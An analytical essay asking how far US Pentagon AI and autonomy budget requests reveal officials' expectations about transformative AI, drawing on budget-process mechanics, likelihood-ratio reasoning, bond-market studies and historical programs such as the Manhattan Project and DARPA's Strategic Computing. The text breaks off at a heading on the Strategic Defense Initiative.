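# US defense AI budget requests as evidence of expectations about transformative AI

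## How the Pentagon asks for money, and what transformative AI means

The Pentagon, or US Department of Defense, asks Congress for money once a year as part of the President's budget. (The department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) Its requests for fiscal year 2024 (1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024) and later years have included headline totals for artificial intelligence or for autonomous machines, as some earlier requests did. These totals are puzzling because officials call AI decisive for future wars, yet the department's *Defense Budget Overview* (2023) lists $1.8 billion for it in a request of $842.0 billion, about 0.2 percent. The share was about the same a year later.

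Pentagon budget requests for AI are evidence of what officials expect from transformative AI, but how strong that evidence is depends partly on the budget process and partly on what kind of AI the officials had in mind. The process is slow and hard to follow from outside.

### From a service's plan to a payment

An Army request for AI research money must first go through the Pentagon's Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution process (PPBE), which dates to 1961, when Robert McNamara was Secretary of Defense. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress set up to study the process, described the usual calendar. In February, the Secretary's office issues guidance on priorities, most of it secret, and a spending limit for each service. The Army then draws up a five-year plan within its limit, in which AI research competes with helicopters and barracks for money. Analysts in the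 Secretary's office review the plan. In late summer, the Army turns the plan's first year into a budget estimate, and the comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, checks it.

The estimate then typically goes to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, in December and to Congress in February, according to the *Defense Primer* (2024) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The Pentagon keeps the later years of the plan as five-year projections in a database, the Future Years Defense Program, which it updates with every request. *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*, by one of the service's analysts (McGarry 2022), describes the process as an arena for institutional politics as well as for analysis. The resulting figure is a bargain among many offices and probably doesn't match any single official's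 forecast.

At this point the Army's dollar is still a proposal, and Congress acts on it twice. The yearly National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and recommends funding levels, but, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes, it provides no money. The money comes from a separate appropriations act, in which Congress can grant the dollar, cut it or add another. When Congress is late in passing that act, as it often is, a stopgap law keeps existing programs running and generally forbids new ones, which affects novel technology most.

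After the appropriation, the Army can obligate the dollar, which legally commits the government, usually through a signed contract. Payment follows when the contractor delivers and sends a bill, sometimes years later. Money for day-to-day operations normally lapses if nobody obligates it within the year; research money lasts two years and most procurement money three. Officials can also move funds between programs in the meantime, though Sayer (2024), in *Defense Resourcing for the Future*, put the wait at about three months or longer. A news story about Pentagon "AI spending" may refer to any of these stages, and the amounts can differ a lot.

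### Discretionary, mandatory and the three accounts

Discretionary funding is money that Congress provides in the annual appropriations acts. Mandatory funding comes from other laws, and for most of the government it means programs such as Social Security. The Pentagon used to have little mandatory funding. Keys and McGarry (2023), in *FY2024 Defense Budget Request*, counted $21.5 billion, compared with $842.0 billion in discretionary funding.

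That changed with fiscal 2026, when the Trump administration asked for $848.3 billion in discretionary funding and counted on another $113.3 billion from reconciliation, a type of budget bill that needs only a simple Senate majority and so can pass on one party's votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the mandatory funding sought through reconciliation grew to $350 billion for fiscal 2027, on top of $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding, and was meant to pay for priorities including drones and AI. The acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the department wanted mandatory funding for one-time increases and because it gave more freedom over when to commit the money.

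Reconciliation money is harder to trace. The reconciliation law of July 2025 provided $156.2 billion for defense, available for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. The law came without the explanatory statement that normally ties each sum to a budget line. A request for mandatory money also depends on Congress passing a second, more partisan bill.

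Mandatory funding also complicates percentages. For fiscal 2024, the choice of denominator hardly matters. The $1.8 billion requested for AI is 0.21 percent of the Pentagon's discretionary request and 0.20 percent of the $910.8 billion for all national defense, which includes nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy. For fiscal 2027, including mandatory funding increases the denominator by almost a third.

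Most of the discretionary budget falls into a few large accounts, and AI spending can appear in three of them. Research, development, test and evaluation ($218.8 billion requested for fiscal 2027) pays for inventing and testing new technology, such as software that recognizes vehicles in drone footage. Procurement ($257.1 billion) buys finished equipment. Operation and maintenance ($338.6 billion) covers running costs, including fuel and many software subscriptions.

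These boundaries suit ships better than software. Sayer, who was the reform commission's executive director, gave the example of TITAN, an Army ground station that uses AI to sort intelligence from many sensors. Its funding was split across two accounts and four budget lines, with four separate volumes of justification. For fiscal 2024 the Army moved TITAN's procurement funding into research because the technology was not ready. Anyone tracking AI funding through the research account alone would have seen an increase that was partly relabeled procurement money.

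### What counts as a "line"

Press reports use "budget line" for at least three different things. In the research account, the actual line is the program element, a numbered unit the Pentagon uses to request and track money. The department sends Congress a full list of program elements with each request; the fiscal 2026 list is the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025). Procurement has its own numbered line items, and operation and maintenance uses broader groupings such as "Base Operations Support", where software spending can be easy to miss.

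A single program element can cover many activities. Elements organize the whole five-year plan, including spending well beyond research, and the reform commission used the one for F-16 squadrons as an example. That element, 0207133F (the final F stands for Air Force), covers fighter squadrons, several kinds of maintenance, wing headquarters and weapons security. Similarly, an element with "artificial intelligence" in its title may also fund other work, and some AI projects are funded under titles that don't include the term.

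The $1.8 billion for AI in the fiscal 2024 overview, a summary document, covers a theme that includes workforce development and data management as well as AI tools. It appears on a slide about innovation, alongside $145.0 billion for the whole research account and $115 million for the Office of Strategic Capital, which tries to draw private investment into defense technology. The slide's layout doesn't show that the first figure is for a theme, the second for an account, and the third for an office.

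The AI figure is a crosscut total, which means Pentagon officials went through many budget lines, decided how much of each counted as AI, and added up the parts. Congress does not vote on this total. The total can rise without any new money if officials widen the definition of AI, and it can leave out real AI work if they define AI narrowly.

The fiscal 2026 request shows how the three get mixed up. It included $13.4 billion for autonomy, which a senior official described as newly broken out as its own category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money spread across 348 lines, which is best taken as a rough count because the analysis relied on searching budget documents for words such as "autonomous". CDO Magazine's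 *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) mistakenly described the new category as "a dedicated budget line".

### Release dates and the planning lag

Because the process takes a long time, each request reflects what officials thought well before it was published. The right-hand column below follows the usual calendar, though actual dates vary somewhat from year to year.

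| Request | Reached Congress | Services drew up their plans and estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 9 March 2023 | February to late summer 2022 |
| Fiscal 2025 | March 2024 | February to late summer 2023 |
| Fiscal 2026 | Outline on 2 May 2025, detail in June 2025 | 2024; a new administration revised the result in 2025 |
| Fiscal 2027 | Outline on 3 April 2026, detail on 21 April 2026 | 2025 |

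OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to large language models, on 30 November 2022. By then the fiscal 2024 request was nearly finished. According to McGarry, officials were already programming and budgeting for fiscal 2024 in June 2022, while also planning for fiscal 2025. In a normal year the Pentagon issues its program decisions in early November and its last budget decisions in late November or early December. People inside the department told the reform commission that late changes happen only when senior leaders consider an issue important enough and all parties agree. GPT-4, OpenAI's much stronger successor, came out on 14 March 2023, five days after the President sent the request.

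The small AI total for fiscal 2024 is very weak evidence about how officials reacted to modern language models, because they had mostly settled it before there was much to react to. It is better evidence about how they saw AI in early and mid-2022, when GPT-3 was two years old. The fiscal 2025 request is stronger evidence of their reaction, since the services built it in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, though they worked from guidance that was begun earlier.

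The lag doesn't explain every omission, because an administration can ask for money within months when it considers something urgent. The fiscal 2027 request left out the cost of the 2026 war with Iran because officials had drawn it up before the fighting, as Hurst acknowledged in the Washington Examiner's *$1.5 trillion national defense budget does not include Iran war costs* (2026). The White House then sent Congress a supplemental request, which falls outside the yearly cycle, in June 2026. Such a request is easier to justify for a war already under way than for a forecast about technology.

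### What the AI terms mean

Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. A general who calls AI decisive may mean only that the side with faster targeting software will win the battle, which could be true even if AI leaves the wider economy much as it was. Officials can therefore expect AI to matter a great deal in war without expecting transformative AI.

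Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. "Transformative" refers to an AI system's effects on the world rather than its abilities, so a system could be one without being the other. A specialized system that made nuclear submarines easy to find might upset the balance of power without being general. AGI might take years to change much if it were expensive to run or institutions were slow to use it.

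A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but stopped being one as stronger models replaced it. Officials who plan budgets two years ahead therefore have trouble naming the model they will eventually pay for.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out tasks without continuous human control, and it need not involve advanced AI. This matters because the Pentagon's headline figure was for AI in the fiscal 2024 and 2025 requests but for autonomy in fiscal 2026. For example, a crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, over a satellite link, and people decide when to fire. Its autopilot holds course and altitude with control methods much older than machine learning. Buying another Reaper would increase spending on uncrewed aircraft without requiring any progress in AI.

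The official wording allows for such purchases. Of the $13.4 billion, $9.4 billion was for "unmanned and remotely-operated aerial vehicles", according to a defense official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The software that lets the various machines operate together accounted for $1.2 billion, or 9 percent. This software is the part closest to AI, but much of its work may be route planning and collision avoidance, which don't require a frontier model. A total for drones and robot boats would also leave out some advanced AI, such as a language model that summarizes intelligence reports for an analyst, which has hardly any autonomy.

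## How spending can and cannot reveal what officials expect

Economists often infer what people believe from what they buy, a method called revealed preference. For example, a family that buys flood insurance probably thinks its house could flood. An inference from the Pentagon's requests to its officials' beliefs about AI works the same way and needs four premises:

1. Officials hold some expectation about how much AI will change.
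2. That expectation affects what they want to buy.
3. They are free to buy it.
4. Outsiders can see the purchase.

If all of these conditions held, a small AI request would show that officials expected little from AI. Because each sometimes fails, a small request is weaker evidence of low expectations.

### Whose expectation the figure measures

The Pentagon employs millions of people who disagree about AI, and many of them have probably never formed a view on transformative AI. Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist who dominated the study of American budgeting from the 1960s to the 1990s, wrote that the crucial question in budgeting is "whose preferences are to prevail". *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting* (Jones and McCaffery 1994), a review of his work written for the Navy's comptroller, describes who takes part in that contest over the defense budget. The White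 House budget office treats most departments as adversaries, but it works with the Defense Secretary's office as a partner, and the two agree on a spending ceiling early. Congress pushes projects on the department to protect local jobs, and the department spreads its programs over as many districts as it can to build support.

*Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner 2012) describes a model by the sociologist John Padgett in which the President decides on broad totals with the economy and war in mind, cabinet secretaries and the White House budget office set priorities among programs, and program chiefs and budget examiners work out what each program needs. The Pentagon's overall request mostly reflects the President's views on war and the deficit, while the share for AI reflects the priorities of the Secretary and the services. A single program element may reflect the judgment of a program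 manager who knows a lot about AI but controls very little money.

The requests are mainly evidence about whether the few people who could change them believed in transformative AI strongly enough to do so. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) describes budgets as collective decisions that depend on incoming information, decision makers' preferences and the institutions they work in. A small AI figure could therefore mean that leaders hadn't heard the case for transformative AI, that they had heard it and weren't persuaded, or that they were persuaded and couldn't get the money approved. This means the requests can't show whether officials held mild beliefs about transformative AI. But a President and a Secretary of Defense who both felt sure that AI would transform the balance of power within a decade could change the figure, and they would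 have a strong reason to.

### Why most budget lines barely move

Wildavsky is best known for the theory of incremental budgeting. In this theory, officials take last year's amount as the base and argue over small changes to it, because nobody has the time or information to rebuild the budget from nothing each year. His early work left defense out as a special case, but he added a chapter on it after defense insiders told him that budgeting worked the same way there. If the theory holds for AI, a program that starts small will stay small for years, whatever its managers believe.

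Baumgartner's data support the theory for most years and contradict it for a few. They cover yearly changes in about 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008, almost 4,000 observations. The great majority of changes lie between a 5 percent cut and a 15 percent increase, but extreme changes, including increases of 150 percent and above, are much more common than in a bell curve. Political scientists call this pattern of long stability with occasional bursts punctuated equilibrium. Baumgartner argues that the bursts tend to come when events discredit the existing policy and a rival idea is ready to replace it. Padgett's model includes a term for the same inertia. The more confidence budget analysts have in last year's estimate, the less new information changes it.

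A flat AI request is therefore normal, and officials could have changed their minds a good deal while the request stayed flat. A request that suddenly multiplies is rare enough to need an explanation. These percentages should be applied to AI with some caution, because Baumgartner's categories run to billions of dollars and small programs' budgets jump more easily. Growth from $10 million to $30 million triples an office's budget but is very weak evidence of what anyone expects of the future.

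### How far a flat request should move an estimate

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of this request if leaders hold the belief, divided by its probability if they don't. A ratio of 1 means the request is no evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the request counts against the belief.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. Suppose that a reader starts out 20 percent confident that Pentagon leaders expect transformative AI within ten years. The AI request then comes in flat in a year with a legal cap on defense spending, as fiscal 2025 had. Say that a flat request has a probability of 0.6 if leaders hold the belief and 0.9 if they don't. The reader's new estimate is

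(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.84, or about 14 percent.

Without the cap, leaders who hold the belief are much freer to act on it, so the probability that they send a flat request falls to 0.2, while the other figure stays at 0.9. The estimate becomes 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5 percent. A flat request therefore cuts the reader's confidence by almost three-quarters, compared with less than a third under the cap.

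A cap on the defense budget weakens the evidence because it can lead officials who expect transformative AI to request as little for it as officials who don't. Every extra dollar for AI has to come from a ship, a pay raise or another program, and the people who run those programs resist. But a cap can explain the absence of a crash program much better than the absence of an extra billion dollars, since leaders could have doubled the fiscal 2024 request for AI by cutting everything else by about 0.2 percent.

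Repeating the calculation for every flat request would also be a mistake. Three in a row at the capped ratio would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 7 percent only if the requests were independent. In practice, many of the same officials write consecutive requests, starting from the same five-year plan, so three flat requests are stronger evidence than one but much weaker than three independent ones.

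### What three views of AI would put in the budget

The items in a budget request can help show what officials expect from AI even when the total does not. Officials who regard AI as ordinary software, those who expect it to produce better weapons, and those who expect transformative AI soon could all request the same amount, but they would request it for different things.

| Part of the budget | AI as ordinary software | AI as better weapons and autonomy | Near-term transformative AI |
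|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Rented commercial cloud services | Chips aboard vehicles, and enough data-center capacity to train narrow models | Very large clusters that the government owns or reserves, with their own power supply |
| Model security | Ordinary cybersecurity | Protection against jamming, capture and tampering | Protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against foreign intelligence services |
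| Evaluation | Acceptance tests by the buyer | Weapons trials and safety reviews | Permanent teams that test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for resistance to human control |
| Continuity planning | Backups for outages | Ways to fight when communications fail | Plans for command, staffing and the economy if AI advances abruptly or a rival gets there first |
| Five-year projection | Roughly level after inflation | Growth in step with weapons production | Steep growth, with totals that multiply within a few years |

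Some rows are better evidence than others of what officials expect. Steep growth in spending is ambiguous, because a plan to buy many thousands of drones would also produce it. Spending on computing is somewhat better evidence, though a targeting program also needs data centers.

Model security, evaluation and continuity planning are cheap by Pentagon standards. A hundred-person team testing frontier models might cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which no budget cap would rule out. If leaders expected transformative AI soon and still requested no money for any of this work, their behavior would be hard to explain. However, such small items are difficult to find in the budget documents.

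### Low spending with high expectations

Officials might expect a great deal from AI and still request little, because private firms are already paying to develop it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. These totals include some spending that isn't for AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Next to such sums, another billion dollars from the Pentagon would hardly speed up the arrival of AGI, so an official might decide to wait and buy the result.

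Software can cost far less than a buyer would be willing to pay for it, and a budget shows only the price paid. If an intelligence agency would pay $1 billion a year for a language model but the developer charges $10 million, its budget will show $10 million. A second agency that saw the model as a modest convenience would pay the same price, so the two budgets would not show that the first agency valued it far more.

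Wachter and Wachter infer expectations about AI from the firms' spending, as one might hope to do with the Pentagon's. They estimate that AI productivity would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment planned through 2027. The inference depends on firms trying to maximize their value and risking bankruptcy if the profits don't come. The Pentagon earns no profits and can't go bankrupt, and an official who buys too much or too little AI seldom faces consequences for the mistake. Its spending is therefore much weaker evidence of what its officials believe.

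Secrecy can also hide spending. The Pentagon classifies some programs, and the government kept even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, secret from most of Congress. Secrecy could plausibly explain a missing $200 million, but it is a poor explanation for a missing $100 billion, which would have been about 12 percent of the department's fiscal 2024 request. Large computing projects also need land, power lines and many thousands of chips, all of which leave traces outside the budget.

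Each of these explanations fits some parts of the table better than others. Private investment is a good reason for the Pentagon not to build a frontier model, but not a good reason to forgo continuity plans, because private firms won't write those for it.

### High spending with low expectations

A large request also doesn't prove that officials expect transformative AI. Jones and McCaffery note that defense totals, unlike education or health totals, are an instrument of foreign policy, because other countries watch them and respond. An administration may announce a big AI figure mainly to impress China, or because China announced one first. It may want to keep American drone makers and chip plants in business, an industrial policy that would make sense even if AI turned out to be a modest technology. Companies and members of Congress also lobby for contracts. Defense bills attract unrelated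 items because they are among the few bills that have to pass each year. The 1994 defense budget, for example, contained money for breast cancer research and museums.

These motives make a steep rise weaker evidence of the belief. In the illustrative example without a cap, a steep rise has a probability of 0.8 if leaders hold the belief and 0.1 if they don't, so seeing one would raise the estimated probability that they do from 20 percent to 67 percent. If rivalry and lobbying would produce a steep rise half the time even without the belief, the 0.1 becomes 0.5 and the estimate rises only to 29 percent.

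Political scientists distinguish cheap talk, which is about as easy for an insincere speaker as for a sincere one, from costly signals. In 2023 CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI and listed four ways governments can send costly signals: tying their hands with public commitments, sinking costs at the start, taking on installment costs that fall due later, and paying costs up front that they can partly recover. A general's speech about AI is close to cheap talk, while a finished data center is a sunk cost. A five-year projection resembles a weak promise of installments, since the Pentagon rewrites its projections every year without penalty.

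How much a budget request reveals about officials' expectations depends on what the money displaces. If an AI program takes money from a fighter jet under a fixed ceiling, officials have given up something to fund it. Money added on top of the regular budget requires no comparable sacrifice, so requesting it is a weaker sign of conviction. CSET warned that signals can be unintended and that foreign observers may misread them, a particular danger with budget totals whose definitions change from year to year.

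### The parallel with interest rates

Other researchers have tried to infer expectations of transformative AI from bond markets, where people risk their own money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish began the debate with an online post in January 2023. They observed that real interest rates (rates after inflation) on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and argued that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong about it.

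Their reasoning is that people like to spread their spending evenly over time. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to save today, and so does someone who expects to be dead. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the simplest textbook version,

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of death.

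With impatience at 1 percent, aversion at 1 and no risk of death, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. The academic version that the three published that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses 30 percent growth as its threshold for transformative AI that remains under human control, and human extinction as the outcome if control fails. The prospect of either outcome raises real interest rates. That makes rates a clearer guide to expectations than share prices, which a boom could raise and a risk of extinction would lower. The paper also found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89.

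In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that the American 30-year real interest rate was 2.75 percent by the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He took this as evidence against extremely fast growth in the near term and called the method "a simple gut check". Growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect this way.

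The method is also poor at detecting outcomes that investors consider possible but unlikely. Suppose investors come to see a 20 percent chance that a 30-year bond will be worthless to them because they will be either dead or extremely rich. The bond's price should fall by at most 20 percent, which adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate over 30 years. Halperin put the rise in long-term rates since the depths of the COVID-19 pandemic at three to four points, most of it probably for ordinary monetary reasons, so a change of 0.7 points could easily go unnoticed.

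Critics have attacked the argument's premises one by one, and they could do the same to an argument based on the Pentagon's budget. A reply titled *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (the EMH is the hypothesis that markets use information efficiently) argues that well-informed investors can't get rich by betting on early AGI. The bet ties up their money until the money no longer matters, so they spend more on themselves instead, and one person's spending is too small to move the market. This problem is serious when only a few people expect early AGI, but less serious when most people do, because their combined saving would fall. A single Pentagon official who expects early AGI is in much the same position as a lone investor, with too little influence to move the budget.

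Sources also disagree about which way interest rates should move. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not one thing, so a forecast of faster growth doesn't settle the direction of rates. Caleb Maresca's models have produced both results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who expect AI to replace human labor compete to own a share of its future earnings, and rates rise well before any breakthrough. In a later Maresca paper, which the financial newsletter Blockworks compared with the first, the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent.

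The best evidence on market behavior fits poorly with the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mostly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected AGI sooner. In a standard model, the declines would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance.

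In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue instead that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, so good news about AI makes government debt safer and lowers yields. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the debt's fundamental value. Andrews and Farboodi accept that their data can't distinguish between such explanations. They conclude only that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the price of an asset with no direct connection to AI.

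Economists disagree about whether belief in transformative AI should raise or lower bond yields, but it should fairly clearly raise spending on some of the thousands of lines in a defense budget, such as the protection of model weights. Budgets are weaker evidence than bond yields in another respect, because no trader profits by correcting the Pentagon's mistakes. Officials can therefore hold a wrong expectation, or fail to act on a right one, for many years.

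### A forecast that spending can check

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a prediction about the US government that can be partly checked against a budget. He wrote in *IV. The Project*, from the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027. He predicted that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure location, and the country would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time. The project would also guard its model weights against Chinese espionage and work on keeping superintelligent systems under control. The right-hand column of the table above lists the same kinds of purchase.

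Aschenbrenner expected the government to be late and then to move all at once, as it did in spring 2020, when Congress went from near indifference about COVID-19 to spending more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. Because this forecast includes small requests for fiscal 2024 to 2026, those requests are little evidence for or against it. The forecast becomes testable with the requests for fiscal 2027 and 2028 and any supplemental request.

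The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program give a rough idea of the scale to look for. At their peaks, each cost 0.4 percent of GDP, which would be about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That is more than 50 times what the Pentagon requested for AI in fiscal 2024.

Spending on things other than AI could also indicate what officials expect. Situational Awareness argues that the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Officials who agreed would hesitate to order warships meant to serve for decades, although they might keep buying some weapons to deter an attack in the meantime.

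The phrase "some form" makes part of the forecast vague. Aschenbrenner did not insist on nationalization and thought that the AI companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, or enter a joint venture with the government. Private investors could pay for most of a joint venture that the government directed, so the defense budget might hardly change. Washington could therefore take control of AGI development with little effect on the Pentagon's requests, but the claim that Congress will appropriate trillions could not come true without a visible effect on them.

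## What past defense budgets revealed about expected technologies

For a few older programs, declassified papers and interviews make it possible to compare what officials privately expected with what the public budget suggested at the time. These programs include the Manhattan Project; Strategic Computing, a Pentagon AI program of the 1980s; the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield; and the Apollo moon landings. Strategic Computing is the closest precedent for today's AI requests. Apollo was a NASA program rather than a defense one, but it is a standard example of a government spending heavily on a new technology.

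### The Manhattan Project

The US government's first spending on the atomic bomb was $6,000 in February 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. An early estimate of the project's total cost was about $148 million. The final cost was $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Even someone who had seen the secret early plans would have badly underestimated what the government would spend.

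At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 1 percent of federal spending and about 0.4 percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to 1946, which is hard to reconcile with Atomic Archive's statement that the project had already spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

The War Department paid for the Manhattan Project with funds that Congress had provided for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production". Patterson, the department's second-ranking civilian, described the arrangement to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). He wrote that he and General George Marshall had explained the need for large sums to a House subcommittee in closed, off-the-record sessions. By February 1945 the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing rumors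 of waste from their constituents. Patterson told three members that he did not know the nature of the project himself. One of the three, Albert Engel of Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation, and Patterson advised Stimson to show him a rough breakdown of the department's spending on land, housing and roads.

The largest known concealment was $800 million for the atomic bomb, which a 1944 military spending bill listed under "expediting production." Only seven or eight members of Congress knew, according to New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about the line.

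Three months before the first test, Groves (1945), the general in charge of the project, told Stimson in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and that the weapon "should be a decisive factor in winning the present war". A reader of the 1944 bill could not have guessed any of this. The bill would have used the same words, "expediting production", if the money had been for tank factories, so the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities was close to 1.

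Searching the bill for research money would have helped little, even if nobody had disguised the money. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the uranium and plutonium, took about 80 percent of the spending, while the Los Alamos laboratory took 4 percent. The construction sites and the recruiting of workers, which constituents had noticed, were better evidence than the budget, though they showed only that the government was building something enormous, not what it was.

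The journalist Tim Weiner regards the 1944 line as the start of the "black budget", the practice of hiding secret programs under vague or misleading headings. The practice still limits what outsiders can infer from the budget, since the fiscal 2027 request includes classified AI funding.

### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to build intelligent machines. *Strategic Computing* described computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason, and suggested that they could "fundamentally change the nature of future conflicts". DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in fiscal 1985 and $150 million in fiscal 1986, for a total of about $600 million over the first five years.

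The plan included a demonstration for each of the main services. For the Army, DARPA would build a driverless scout vehicle that could cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, avoid obstacles and report what it detected. Air Force pilots would get a "pilot's associate", software that monitored the aircraft's systems and advised on tactics. The Navy's system would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group by estimating where enemy forces were, simulating possible strikes and drafting a plan of operations.

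*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history based on interviews and internal papers, is the main source on what DARPA's managers privately believed. It describes a disagreement between Robert Cooper, the agency's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office. Kahn thought that microchips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances, and that together they would produce machine intelligence. He did not want to promise particular products because he thought nobody could predict where the research would lead. Cooper also believed in the program, but he insisted on military demonstrations because he didn't think Congress would pay for it without them.

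Cooper also used Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers, to alarm Congress, even though he and Kahn had visited Japan and privately concluded that the Japanese were far behind. DARPA was therefore sincerely optimistic about machine intelligence, but it exaggerated the Japanese threat and some of its confidence about the demonstrations to sell the program. Some outsiders did not share its optimism, including Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers. He sat on a Pentagon advisory panel that endorsed the program, but he doubted that AI was as ready as the plan assumed.

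DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to accounts Roland and Shiman obtained. They also heard that secret money had moved in and out of the program's budget, though a former DARPA official estimated that the amounts roughly canceled out. The total was more than the computing office had spent in its first twenty years, so anyone following the office would have seen spending jump and could have correctly inferred that its managers expected something new.

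The program's share of the defense budget would have suggested the opposite. After cuts, Strategic Computing received $116 million for fiscal 1986. The proposed Pentagon budget that year was $292 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for 'Star Wars' Research*, so the program's share was 0.04 percent. The share was tiny because Kahn and Cooper controlled only a small part of the budget, so it is weak evidence of what they expected. It may be fair evidence, though, that the generals and admirals were thinking little about AI.

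The demonstrations had mixed results. The driverless vehicle avoided obstacles in tests in 1987, but its vision software could not reliably turn camera data into a coherent picture, and DARPA canceled it within about a year. In March 1988 a version of the pilot's associate dealt with a stuck fuel valve and replanned a mission in a simulator, but it needed 180 minutes for 30 minutes of flying, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The project ended in the early 1990s without a system ready for combat. By 1987 the Pacific Fleet routinely used the Navy's software to track which ships were ready for duty. The software did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours. The speech and language programs met or exceeded their 1983 goals, but DARPA did not get the general machine intelligence it had set out to build.

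Some of the cuts to Strategic Computing had nothing to do with AI. A deficit law passed in December 1985 forced cuts across the government. Reagan exempted military personnel and his missile shield, so the Pentagon's other programs absorbed the share of the cuts that these would have taken. Strategic Computing money at DARPA's main computing office fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million for the year. DARPA's leaders also moved computing funds to projects they preferred, such as anti-tank weapons.

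A later cut did reflect lower expectations. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that AI lacked both the computing power and the basic ideas it needed, and compared the work to rowing to the moon. He reduced the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 and favored faster general-purpose computers instead. Yet Strategic Computing as a whole had its largest budget, $132 million, in fiscal 1988, during this decline. Anyone who tracked only the total would have thought that DARPA's confidence in AI was rising, even though Schwartz had largely lost confidence in it.

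Strategic Computing's plan and budget together were good evidence of what DARPA expected in 1983, but much worse evidence of what AI would be able to do ten years later, which can't be settled from any budget.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

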